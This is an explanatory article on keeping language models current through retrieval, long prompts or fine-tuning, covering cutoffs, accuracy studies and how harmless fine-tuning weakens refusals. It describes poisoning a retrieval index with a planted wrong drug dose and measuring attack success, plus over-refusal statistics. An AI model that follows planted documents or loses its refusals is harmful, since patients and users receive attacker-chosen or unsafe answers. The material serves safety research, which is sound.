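# Keeping language models current by retrieval, long documents or fine-tuning, and the effects on safety

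## How a language model goes out of date and how it is updated

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its developer trains it on a very large collection of text, adjusting the numbers in its network, called weights, to improve the predictions. The date on which this collection effectively ends is the model's knowledge cutoff. The weights contain little or no information about later laws, prices and medical findings.

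Developers and their customers can give a finished model newer information in several ways. They can search a collection of documents whenever a question arrives and give the model the best matches, which is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. They can also put whole manuals in the prompt before the question, or train the model's weights further on new text. Any of these methods can change more than the model's knowledge. A model that used to decline requests for help with a crime may start to comply, its character and judgements may shift, and the new text may come from someone hostile. Experiments do not all agree on how large these effects are for each method.

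### Why the stated cutoff can mislead

Even the newest commercial models are about half a year out of date. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a cutoff of June 2026 for its current Claude models, and in December 2026 OpenAI's *Compare models* page gave cutoffs of 18 May and 1 June 2026 for its two latest models.

Anthropic publishes two dates for each model, a reliable knowledge cutoff and a training data cutoff. Its page on an earlier model, *Claude Fable 5.1*, defines the reliable knowledge cutoff as "the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable". The training data cutoff is the date on which the data ends. The two dates are the same for Fable 5.1. For the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable cutoff is February 2025 and the training data cutoff is July 2025, so Anthropic does not vouch for the model's knowledge of the last five months covered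 by its training data.

The gap can be much wider. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, defined a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version that the model fits best. They collected monthly copies of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and computed each model's perplexity on them. Perplexity is low when a model predicts a text well, so the month with the lowest perplexity is the effective cutoff. For RedPajama, an open model, that month was in mid-2019, even though its training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023.

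Cheng and colleagues then found two causes in the training data. Developers take most of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and its new releases contain many old pages. The software that removes duplicates also misses copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's data predated 2023, and the old versions outweighed the single fresh one. Another dataset, the Pile, supports this explanation. The Pile's creators deliberately included a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and models trained on it sharply matched that month. Once developers removed the extra copies, the effective cutoff moved earlier. This evidence comes from open models that are now several years old, and commercial developers may clean their data better.

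Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, used a method that also works on closed models. They asked each model 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, scored the answers from 0 to 2, and looked for event dates at which the scores suddenly fell. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a stated cutoff of July 2024, but its scores fell at September 2023, and when asked for its cutoff it answered September 2021. Claude Sonnet 4 had a stated cutoff of January 2025, and its scores fell at February 2023 and again at December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such partial cutoffs correspond to separate stages of training. The first drop may also partly reflect caution, because Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer nearly half of the questions from the period between the two drops.

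Models also differ in how they handle questions beyond their knowledge. After its last drop, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of the questions. The small Gemma 3 4B declined about 13% and guessed at the rest. Training on recent text also does not guarantee that a model can recall it. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for models that check citations, found that a late cutoff was necessary but not sufficient for verifying recent papers.

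Outdated models can give wrong answers to medical questions. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers calls for intervention. The European Union had made that value its biological limit in February 2024, but the model relied on older, laxer American thresholds and expressed no uncertainty. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of legal question answering, describes a test of eight models on medical questions whose accepted answers had changed. The models often gave the outdated answer, apparently because their training data contains so much older literature.

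*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that when questions named the year of a superseded guideline, models reached only 25% to 54% of the accuracy they had on the current version. Both this finding and the apparently contrary one before it can hold, because a model may repeat the old answer when a question mentions no date and still fail to produce it when the question names the year. One would expect this if the weights hold several versions of a fact without reliable dates attached.

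In an invented example, a hospital uses an assistant with a cutoff of June 2026. That September, a medical body lowers the maximum daily dose of a drug for patients with weak kidneys from 40 mg to 20 mg. A nurse asks the assistant for the limit, but its weights still hold the 40 mg figure, probably from many copies of the old guideline.

### Retrieval

Lewis and Perez (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They combined the knowledge in the model's weights, which they called parametric memory, with a searchable index of Wikipedia, which they called non-parametric memory. They also did some training of the model, but many later systems leave the model unchanged and only add the retrieved passages to its prompt.

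The hospital first builds the index by splitting its guidelines into passages and storing them in a form that a computer can search quickly. For scale, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) split the English Wikipedia into 20,464,398 paragraphs in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*.

When the nurse asks a question, a program called the retriever ranks the passages. A common keyword method, BM25, scores each passage by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. The alternative, dense retrieval, uses neural networks to turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that are close together when the meanings are similar. *Accelerating Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) describes dense retrieval as the state of the art. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports that combinations of the two methods consistently beat either alone. The usual explanation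 is that keyword search catches exact terms, such as the name of the drug, while embeddings connect the nurse's "weak kidneys" with the guideline's "renal impairment".

The retriever passes on only the k best passages. An and colleagues used five. Software then joins them to an instruction and the question, and the model answers. In the notation of An and colleagues:

r = G(i ⊕ Dₖ ⊕ q)

Here r is the response, G is the model, i is the instruction, Dₖ is the set of k passages, q is the question, and ⊕ is the template that joins the instruction, passages and question into one text. This text is the context, which is everything the model reads before it answers. Without retrieval, the formula becomes r = G(i′ ⊕ q), where i′ is a different instruction. G is the same in both formulas because retrieval does not change the weights.

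The old dose therefore remains in the model's weights. An and colleagues told their models to use only the supplied documents, but a model may not follow that instruction. They tested this by supplying five random, irrelevant passages with harmless factual questions. Microsoft's Phi-3-Medium still answered 28.8% correctly, presumably from its weights, while Llama-3-8B answered only 0.3% correctly. If the search misses the revised guideline, a model like Phi-3-Medium may well answer with the old dose of 40 mg. If the hospital forgot to delete the old guideline from the index, the model may receive both figures.

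Web search works the same way, with the web as the collection. OpenAI offers customers built-in search tools that give models information about events after their cutoff.

### Long documents in the prompt

The hospital could also skip the search and include its whole dosing manual with every question. The formula stays the same except that D is now the complete manual. This removes the risk of a retriever missing the right page, but the model can still overlook it. Gerami, Faghih and Duraiswami (2026), in *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs*, note that models with very large contexts recall the beginning and end of a prompt better than its middle.

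This became practical as context limits grew. Developers measure context in tokens, the word fragments a model processes. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*, a limit of 400,000 tokens let programmers submit entire codebases or lengthy technical documentation in one request. The latest OpenAI and Anthropic models accept about a million tokens, which Anthropic says is roughly 555,000 words.

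With this method, the application has to supply the manual again for each new question. At the $8 per million input tokens that OpenAI charges for its most capable model, a manual of 200,000 tokens adds $1.60 to the cost of a question. Providers reduce this cost by keeping a processed copy of the text, called a cache. Writing the manual to the cache costs $2.00 once, and each question that reuses it costs 8 cents. However, caches are short-lived. Anthropic lists durations of five minutes and one hour.

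### Training the weights

Continued pretraining repeats the first stage of a model's construction on newer text. The model predicts each token from those before it, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the total error

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token xₜ that actually came next. The hospital's model would read the revised guideline, along with articles and lecture notes that mention it, until 20 mg became a likelier continuation than 40 mg.

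In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) did this with six open models of one to eight billion weights, using educational web pages that Common Crawl had collected after each model's cutoff. One version of the data held 6 billion tokens and another 40 billion. Only 30% to 40% of the web addresses were new. The rest were repeat visits to known pages, which Öncel and colleagues say reminded the models of what they already knew. Cheng and colleagues blame the same sort of pages for making effective cutoffs earlier. The repeat pages in a fresh copy of the web therefore help protect a model against forgetting but also supply it with outdated information.

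After pretraining, a language model only continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Öncel and colleagues post-trained two of their models after updating them, first on sample conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and then on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation). In this order, the safety training comes last and acts on the updated weights.

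Fine-tuning a finished assistant reverses the order, because the new material comes after the assistant has learned to refuse. The hospital might write a few hundred questions about the revised guidelines, each with a correct answer, and train the assistant on them. This takes far less text and computing, and the hospital needs no post-training data of its own. But the new training changes the same weights as the earlier training, so it may disturb the assistant's refusals, and no later stage restores them unless someone adds further safety training.

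Training every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, with d rows and m columns, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and m columns, and the rank r is small. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, W contains about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 16, B and A together contain 131,072, or 0.8% as many. Öncel and colleagues found that LoRA at a sufficient rank matched full continued pretraining. That result concerns knowledge and general ability. Whether the small matrices also leave refusal alone is a separate question.

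### Where the new dose sits

| | Retrieval | Long document | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the 20 mg figure | A passage in the index, which enters the context only if the search finds it | The context of every question | Spread through the weights, or in the added LoRA matrices |
| Who can alter it | Anyone who can write to the indexed collection, including strangers if it covers the web | Anyone who can edit the loaded file | Whoever runs the training and, before that, whoever wrote the training text |
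| How long it lasts | Until someone changes the index | As long as the application keeps loading the file | Until further training or a change of model |
| How to remove it | Delete the passage and refresh the index | Stop loading the file | Detach the LoRA matrices, return to earlier weights, or train again |

Deleting a document from an index is easy once somebody knows which one to delete, and Gerami and colleagues tested a way to find it. For each document, they had the model answer repeatedly with that document alone and with the full set, then compared how much the answers varied in meaning. When a poisoned document caused a wrong answer, the method ranked that document as the most influential 86% of the time. It always ranked it in the top three, but this narrows the search only a little because the set had five documents. Asking the model which document it had relied on did somewhat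 worse, at 73% to 87% depending on the model and dataset.

Trained weights provide no comparable shortlist. If the hospital's training text contained a wrong dose, the staff would have to search that text, correct it and train again. In practice, they would first go back to a saved copy of the model. LoRA makes this simpler because it leaves the original W intact unless someone has merged the added matrices into it.

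### Refusal, value stability and injection exposure

Refusal here means declining a harmful request because it is harmful. Declining a harmless one, such as a nurse's question about the lethal dose of a painkiller, is over-refusal. Researchers measure refusal by asking a model many harmful questions and counting how often it complies. An and colleagues used 5,592 questions in 16 risk categories.

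A model may also decline because it has no answer to give, and a simple count of refusals treats this as safe behaviour. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) show the difference in *RAG-Safety-Bench* with a question about a method of causing fatal car accidents described in a certain text. With no documents, Microsoft's Phi-4 declined on the ground that the subject was dangerous and suggested where to get help. With random documents about gardening, it replied that they contained nothing relevant. The second reply is not evidence of what Phi-4 would do if the documents contained the method. Indira Saravanan and Fraser therefore included a test condition in which one document always contains the answer, so a model that declines most likely has another reason.

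Google's Gemma-7B looked safe in the experiments of An and colleagues, with or without retrieval, but much of its apparent safety came from poor reading comprehension. When they gave it 445 harmless questions along with passages that contained the answers, it declined 22.2% of them, against 4.5% for GPT-4o, and often responded, incorrectly, that the passages held nothing relevant. The term "refusal rate" can also mislead, because the rates that Pęzik and colleagues report mostly count answers of "I don't know".

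Since few teams can read thousands of answers by hand, most use a judge model, a language model that labels each answer as safe, unsafe or refused. Judges disagree about which answers are unsafe. Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran LlamaGuard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard on the same answers, and they flagged 14%, 17% and 20% as unsafe, respectively. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.66 between LlamaGuard and WildGuard and just under 0.5 for the other two pairs. On fraud, ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of answers and WildGuard flagged 16.2%. The trends across conditions stayed broadly the same whichever judge they used. A rise measured by one judge is therefore fairly trustworthy, but percentages from two studies that used different judges can't be reliably compared.

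The most common summary figure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts or attacks that produce the unsafe or attacker-chosen result. It depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. An and colleagues ran each attack five times on each of 50 questions. Their ASR@1 is the average success rate over all 250 attempts, and their ASR@5 is the share of questions on which at least one of the five attempts worked. If every attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, ASR@1 would be 20% and ASR@5 would be 67%.

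Injection exposure is how easily outsiders can alter a model's answers or actions through text that it reads or learns from, whether that text contains false claims or hidden instructions. Attack success rate also measures this. If someone slips a page with a limit of 200 mg into the hospital's collection, the rate is the share of dosing questions that the assistant answers with 200 mg. Gerami and colleagues swapped a poisoned document directly into the set that the model received, so the document did not first have to enter the collection and be retrieved. A rate measured this way will overstate the danger to a system whose retriever seldom picks up the planted page.

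Value stability, the degree to which a model's aims, character and judgements stay the same after an update, has no equally standard score. Developers state the values they are aiming for. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, for instance, says that the post-training of Claude Sonnet 5.5 aimed to match its behaviour to the values in a published document, Claude's constitution. This gives others a reference point for measuring stability. The basic method is to give the model the same moral questions, personality questionnaires or tempting situations before and after an update and compare its answers. A refusal test cannot replace this, because a model might still refuse to help with every crime on a list while becoming more flattering or more willing to deceive.

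Such a change can also happen without training. Indira Saravanan and Fraser cite work in which a long, harmless conversation, such as one resembling therapy, moved a model away from its usual assistant character. Evaluations of retrieval and long documents therefore have to compare the same weights with and without the added text.

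## Measurements of how well each method updates knowledge

How much loss of safety is acceptable in an update depends on how much the update improves the model's answers. Researchers usually measure the improvement with questions about events or changes after the model's cutoff. On these questions, putting the right text in the context has in most cases raised accuracy far more than training on plain text. Newer training methods have closed much of the gap, but at considerable expense.

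### Retrieval against fine-tuning

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, made one of the first direct comparisons of the two methods. They collected Wikipedia passages about events in the United States from August to November 2023, after the training cutoffs of the three open models they tested, which have seven billion weights each. GPT-4 wrote four-option multiple-choice questions from the passages, and 910 remained after the researchers checked them by hand. To test retrieval, they used a dense retriever to add up to five passages to each question. To test fine-tuning, they continued pretraining the models on the same passages, which they call unsupervised fine-tuning.

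Retrieval improved accuracy far more than training did. It raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B from 48.1% to 87.5%, while training raised it only to 50.4%. Training lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 35.3% to 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Ovadia and colleagues then had GPT-4 reword each passage ten times and trained the models on the rewordings as well. Mistral reached 58.8%, and every model's accuracy rose with the number of rewordings. They concluded that a model has to be trained on many wordings of a new fact before it can use the fact.

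The design favoured retrieval, as Ovadia and colleagues acknowledge, because each question came from one passage in the index. A hospital's guidelines would be harder to search because several passages may mention the same drug.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, nearly repeated the experiment with more than 10,000 questions about events of 2024. Their questions required a model to combine several facts. They also added a third method, training on questions with their answers. Mistral 7B appears in both studies:

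| Accuracy of Mistral 7B | Ovadia and colleagues, events of 2023 | Yang and colleagues, events of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 48.1% | 27.6% |
| Retrieval | 87.5% | 65.4% |
| Training on plain text | 50.4% | 32.0% |
| Training on plain text and ten rewordings | 58.8% | not tested |
| Training on questions and answers | not tested | 81.3% |

The 81.3% result shows that practice on questions about an event helps a model answer other questions about that event. One model wrote the training questions and another wrote the test questions, but both worked from the same passages. Part of the gain may be skill at the multiple-choice format, because Yang and colleagues also fitted the trained model with a component that only chooses among the four options. The result is weak evidence of how well a model would learn a guideline change for which nobody wrote a question.

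Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) challenged the early result more strongly in *Synthetic Mixed Training*. They had a 70-billion-weight Llama model turn source documents into two kinds of training text: new documents in varied styles, and questions with explained answers. They then trained an 8-billion-weight Llama on this text and tested it on 4,609 questions about 265 stories. With either kind of text alone, accuracy levelled off below that of retrieval, even at 700 million tokens. An equal mixture reached 67.0% accuracy, a relative gain of 2.6% over retrieval, and focusing each new document on one question raised the gain to 4.4%. Across two models and three collections (stories, medical texts and financial documents), the training beat retrieval in five of six cases. Adding retrieval to the trained models gave a 9.1% gain over retrieval alone. In the experiment of Ovadia and colleagues,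 by contrast, retrieval had worked worse with the fine-tuned models than with the original ones.

Han and colleagues estimate that, to match retrieval, a 14-billion-weight model needs to train on 102 times as many generated tokens as the source contains, and a 1.7-billion-weight model on 813 times as many. If those ratios held for the hospital's 200,000-token manual, the larger model would need about 20 million tokens and the smaller one about 163 million, with more needed whenever the manual changed. The experiment used fixed documents, so it does not show how well such training replaces an old answer like the 40 mg dose.

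### Retrieval against a page placed in the prompt

Models lose some accuracy when they have to search for the right page rather than being given it. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, including footballers' clubs, company figures and drug labels. Without search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered 23.3% of a set of open questions correctly. With search, seven model configurations scored between 85.8% and 95.4%, excluding cases where a model gave no answer.

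Many of the remaining errors arose because a model read only the short extracts in the search results. In one case, Luna searched once, opened no page and confirmed that Alex Chriss ran PayPal, five months after Enrique Lores had taken over. Answers based on extracts alone were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it.

Walters and colleagues then tested the effect of the search using 50 outdated claims about sport. Gemma 4 31B endorsed 14 of them when it had to find the relevant Wikipedia page, and none when the page was already in the prompt. The small Qwen3-8B improved less, endorsing 16 of 49 claims when it had to search and still endorsing 8 with the page in the prompt. Inside that model, the new club ranked above the old one for part of the computation, but in the failed cases the old club overtook it in the final layers.

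The same pattern appears in software, where programming libraries keep changing the functions they offer. In *NovelAPIBench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,670 programming tasks that required new or changed functions and that one small coding model had failed three times without documentation. The model solved 71.4% of them when the prompt included the right function's documentation, and 51.0% when a retriever chose the documentation. Failed searches explain only part of the difference. On 960 tasks for which the retriever found the right function, accuracy was still 6.4 points lower with retrieval, perhaps because other passages distracted the model or because the retriever returned only part of the documentation.

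Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on some functions and tested it on others. When the model had documentation, fine-tuning raised its score from 71.3% to 82.8%, and a variant of the training designed for use with retrieval raised it to 85.3%. Without documentation, neither fine-tuned version scored above 2.3%, so the training made the model better at using documentation but did not remove the need for it.

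Even with full documentation of a library update, models write many programs that fail. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 270 library updates. When the models received only a short description of the change, 42.55% of the programs that adopted it ran correctly. Full documentation raised this to 66.36%. Some of the models were several years old, so newer ones may do better.

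These experiments supplied a single relevant page or entry, which is the best case for the long-document method, because a whole manual also contains thousands of irrelevant lines. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) summarizes earlier comparisons as showing that long prompts are generally more accurate than retrieval but much more expensive. According to *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025), long prompts do better when the evidence is spread evenly over many documents, and retrieval does better when the evidence is sparse and the search works. Neither finding is specific to changed facts. The nurse's question needs one line of one guideline, so the second finding suggests that it suits retrieval, provided the search finds the line.

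### Falling accuracy on the news

Some evidence suggests that an outdated model has trouble even when given current text. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) introduced Daily Oracle, a test that grows every day. For each day, OpenAI models turn six news articles into true/false and multiple-choice questions, phrased as forecasts of what the articles report. An automatic filter removes questions that someone could have answered before the article was published. The published analysis used 31,510 questions from January 2020 to December 2024.

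Over those five years, the average accuracy of the tested models fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true/false questions, where guessing gives 50%, and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple-choice questions. The decline steepened after the cutoff for several models. Dai and colleagues then gave the models up to five retrieved news articles with each question. Recent articles improved accuracy, but it still declined over time. For Llama 3 8B, articles from before its cutoff sometimes made the answers worse.

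This is consistent with the high scores that Walters and colleagues obtained with search, because Dai and colleagues allowed only articles published before the event, so retrieval could supply clues but not the answer. In a more informative test, they gave the model the article each question came from. Accuracy then approached 90%, but for most models it still declined over the years. Dai and colleagues infer that the models' internal representations had become outdated, and they call for continued pretraining. Another possible explanation is that later questions were harder. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024.

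### Continued pretraining on later web text

In September 2026, Öncel and colleagues used Daily Oracle to test that remedy on two OLMo 2 models, three Llama 3 models and Gemma 3 1B. They split the questions at each model's cutoff, which was August 2024 for Gemma and December 2023 for the other five. They trained the models on later web pages, dated up to mid-2025. They did not test retrieval.

Their main measure is Macro-F1. For one possible answer, such as "yes", precision P is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, and recall R is the share of questions with the correct answer "yes" that the model gets right. The F1 score combines them:

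F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each possible answer. It penalises a model that always gives the same answer. On a balanced set of yes/no questions, a model that always answers "yes" has an accuracy of 0.50 but a Macro-F1 of 0.33.

Training raised Macro-F1 on events after the cutoff by 0.043 on average, with gains for five of the six models. OLMo 2 7B gained 0.09 and Gemma 0.07, while Llama 3.2 1B lost 0.01. Scores on events before the cutoff also rose, by 0.027 on average. When Öncel and colleagues repeated the training of two models, their scores on events after the cutoff changed by 0.015 and 0.012, so the smallest individual gains may be noise, but the average gain was statistically significant.

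It is less clear how much of the gain comes from learning new facts. Only about 1% of the questions came from articles in the training text. Öncel and colleagues also wrote questions about pages published after their last training text, which the models could not have learned, and the average gain was still 0.028. Part of the gain therefore comes from something more general, such as familiarity with recent circumstances or skill at this kind of question. The results for Llama 3.2 3B favour familiarity with recent circumstances, because its score rose by only 0.002 on events of 2020 to 2023 but by 0.027, 0.049 and 0.084 on the three half-years from January 2024 to June 2025. These results are not evidence that a nurse could rely on such a model for a single revised dose.

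Models trained on more text per weight tended to learn less. OLMo 2 7B had about 555 training tokens per weight and gained the most, while Llama 3.2 1B had about 7,260 and got worse. This pattern is only suggestive, because it comes from six models and one is a clear exception. If the pattern holds, very heavily trained small models will be the hardest to update in this way.

General ability hardly changed. Öncel and colleagues ran thirteen standard tests, including school science, arithmetic and common-sense reasoning, and each model's average stayed within 0.01 of its original score. The largest loss on any single test was 0.06, for an OLMo 2 model on CommonsenseQA. For most models, the 6 billion tokens of better text worked about as well as the broader 40 billion, and in the two runs they tracked, scores levelled off in the first third of training. They also updated Llama 3.2 3B in three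 successive rounds, each on six months of text. The model ended about where a single large update would have left it, and forgetting did not build up over the rounds.

### What the average gain conceals

A steady average can hide many changed answers. For a given set of questions, Öncel and colleagues define acquisition, A, as the share that the model answered wrongly before training and correctly afterwards. Forgetting, F, is the share that it answered correctly before and wrongly afterwards. The change in accuracy is exactly the difference:

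net gain = A − F

On true/false questions about later events, OLMo 2 7B acquired 25.3% and forgot 13.1%, a net gain of about 12 points. Llama 3.2 1B acquired 10.7% and forgot 11.8%, a net loss of about 1 point.

Across 191 pairs of such figures, from different models and training settings, the two rates rose together. The best-fitting line was

F = 0.60A + 0.025

If a model acquires 20% of the questions, the line predicts forgetting of 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.025 = 0.145, or 14.5%, and a net gain of 5.5 points. On a test of 1,000 questions, 200 answers would become right and 145 would become wrong. Substituting the line into the first equation gives a net gain of 0.40A − 0.025, which is zero when A is 6.25%, so a typical update that acquires less than this lowers accuracy. The line is only a rough guide, since it predicts forgetting of 17.7% for OLMo 2 7B and the actual figure was 13.1%. Overall,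 82% of the training configurations produced a net gain.

Raising the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, increased both acquisition and forgetting. The net gain was greatest at intermediate rates, and no setting produced high acquisition with almost no forgetting. Öncel and colleagues attribute this to networks storing facts in overlapping patterns, so that writing one fact disturbs others.

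Some of the apparent forgetting is probably chance. When a model is guessing at a true/false question, a small change in its weights can flip the guess, which adds to both measured acquisition and measured forgetting. Flips were much rarer on multiple-choice questions for most models. The 145 lost answers in the example therefore probably represent fewer than 145 erased facts. They still matter to users, because the updated hospital model might learn a new dose for one drug and start giving a wrong dose for another. Retrieval avoids this risk because it leaves the weights unchanged.

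### Why the new text should come before post-training

Öncel and colleagues recommend continued pretraining before the model learns to behave as an assistant. To test whether the new knowledge would survive post-training, they applied the same public recipe to the original and updated versions of two models. After supervised fine-tuning, the updated OLMo 2 7B answered about 51.5% of the later-event questions correctly, averaged over the two formats, compared with 48% for the original.

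The evidence from Llama 3.1 8B is weaker. All three updated versions had higher accuracy than the original after supervised fine-tuning, but only one had a clearly higher Macro-F1. Further training on pairs of better and worse answers then slightly helped OLMo and slightly hurt Llama.

With this order, a developer can add knowledge first and keep at least some of it through the later stages. Safety training also comes last, which matters because experiments have found that fine-tuning even on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. However, Öncel and colleagues did not train finished assistants on the new text for comparison, so their results show that the recommended order can work, but not that it works better. The order also requires a model that has not been post-trained and the data to repeat that stage, which a hospital that licenses a finished assistant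 will rarely have.

None of the thirteen tests measures safety, and neither they nor Daily Oracle include a set of harmful requests. The finding that a model loses "almost nothing" from continued pretraining therefore applies only to general ability. A model could keep its scores in science and arithmetic but refuse fewer harmful requests than before.

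## Experiments on harmless fine-tuning and refusal

Fine-tuning an assistant on harmless data can make it refuse fewer harmful requests. Several teams have reproduced this finding since 2023, mostly with small open models. The teams disagree about the size of the effect, partly because they used different models and training settings and partly because fine-tuned models are hard to score.

### The original finding

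Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, started with two assistants that rarely gave harmful answers: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through the company's paid service, and Meta's open Llama-2-7b-Chat. Their main training data came from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They also trained Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, which contains instructions about images. Each model trained for one epoch, or one pass through its data.

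They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibited. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received a 5.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5%, 31.8% | 0.3%, 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5%, 23.9% | 0.6%, 12.1% |
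| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | 0%, 18.8% |

Openly harmful data did far more damage than harmless data. After training on 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate reached 91.8%. But a developer who uploads cooking tips and summaries has less reason to check for a problem. In every harmless run, refusals weakened more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories, so a short test on other subjects could miss the loss.

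Qi and colleagues suggested two explanations. The model may forget its safety training as the weights change, or the new data may consist so consistently of helpful answers that helpfulness overrides caution. Their experiments could not separate the two. Researchers have since looked for causes inside the models, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several, including the idea that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer.

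### How much depends on chance

Most teams train a model once and report the result, but for *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) did each training run five times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the examples. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B separately on Alpaca and Dolly, using 14,624 examples from each dataset. Each run used LoRA and lasted five epochs, with a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after each epoch. That gave 100 checkpoints, and a control experiment brought the total to 150.

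The experiments used SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories. A judge model decided whether each answer fulfilled the request, and the harmfulness score is the share of requests fulfilled. Average harmfulness rose substantially for both models on both datasets, so the increase did not depend on a favorable random seed.

The size of the effect varied between training runs. In the most extreme case, Llama trained on Dolly for four epochs scored from 0.73 to 0.82, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440 between models that a developer would consider identical. Part of the spread came from the random sampling of words when the models answered, since repeated tests of a single checkpoint also gave different scores. If a team trains each version once and reports that a new method cuts harmfulness by five points, the improvement may be due to chance.

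An answer that fulfills a request is also not always harmful. Fraser and colleagues measured the toxicity of answers to the hate-speech requests. Mistral's answers became more toxic with training, while the average toxicity of Llama's changed little even though it complied more often. In one case, Llama responded to a request for political insults with a harmless remark about the economy, and the judge counted the request as fulfilled.

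### Training a model on its own answers

The control experiment tested whether the data or the mechanics of training caused the loss of safety. Fraser and colleagues had Llama write its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then fine-tuned it on those answers. Harmfulness rose much less than with the original answers. With the Dolly questions, the model became safer after one epoch and ended only slightly less safe than it began. Both versions of the experiment used LoRA and compressed weights, so these cannot explain most of the loss.

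Fraser and colleagues infer that the damage comes from the newness of the content. The control supports a weaker conclusion, because a model's own answers give the training very little to change. Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives to an answer y. Training on y moves the weights in the direction ∇ log p(y), which makes y more likely. If the model samples its answers from these same probabilities, the average direction is

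Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. At the start of training, the pushes from different answers cancel out on average. They do not cancel exactly in a real run, which uses a limited number of answers and often a different sampling setting. Still, answers from almost any other writer would move the weights further, whether they differed in facts, style, length or layout.

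New facts are an unlikely explanation here. Fraser and colleagues say the models already knew the general subjects in both datasets. They also describe the original answers as human-written, but Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) note in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* that an OpenAI model generated Alpaca's. Most of what was new to Llama was probably wording and format. A better test would compare the model's refusals after training on each of two sets of answers it wrote in its own style, one with facts it already knew and one with facts from after its cutoff.

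Fraser and colleagues call their starting models instruction-tuned, but the links in their paper lead to the versions Meta and Mistral release before post-training. If the experiments started from those versions, the models had little refusal training to lose. Part of the rise in harmfulness would then come from models learning to answer questions at all, and Llama would have learned less about that from its own answers.

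### Harm that rises and then falls

A second team from the same Canadian laboratory began with finished assistants, which removes that doubt. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argued that safety researchers often choose training settings arbitrarily, whereas a developer keeps the version that performs best on the intended task. They therefore measured accuracy and safety together.

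The researchers trained two Llama and two Qwen models for five epochs with four LoRA settings. The training datasets were Alpaca and four others with answers that a program could check: GSM8k (school mathematics), Science10k (science questions with reasoning), ARC (multiple-choice school science) and BoolQ (true/false questions about a passage). The safety test combined 1,840 unsafe requests from several benchmarks, and the main judge was Meta's Llama Guard 3.

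Harm generally rose in the first one or two epochs and then fell. By the fifth epoch, both 8-billion-weight models were close to their original levels of harm, and only the smallest Llama had become more harmful on average. Accuracy was usually highest at the end, so a developer who chose the most accurate checkpoint would tend to get one of the safer ones. The table gives the percentage of answers that Llama Guard judged harmful, before training and at the most accurate checkpoint for each task.

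| Model | Before | GSM8k | Science10k | ARC | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
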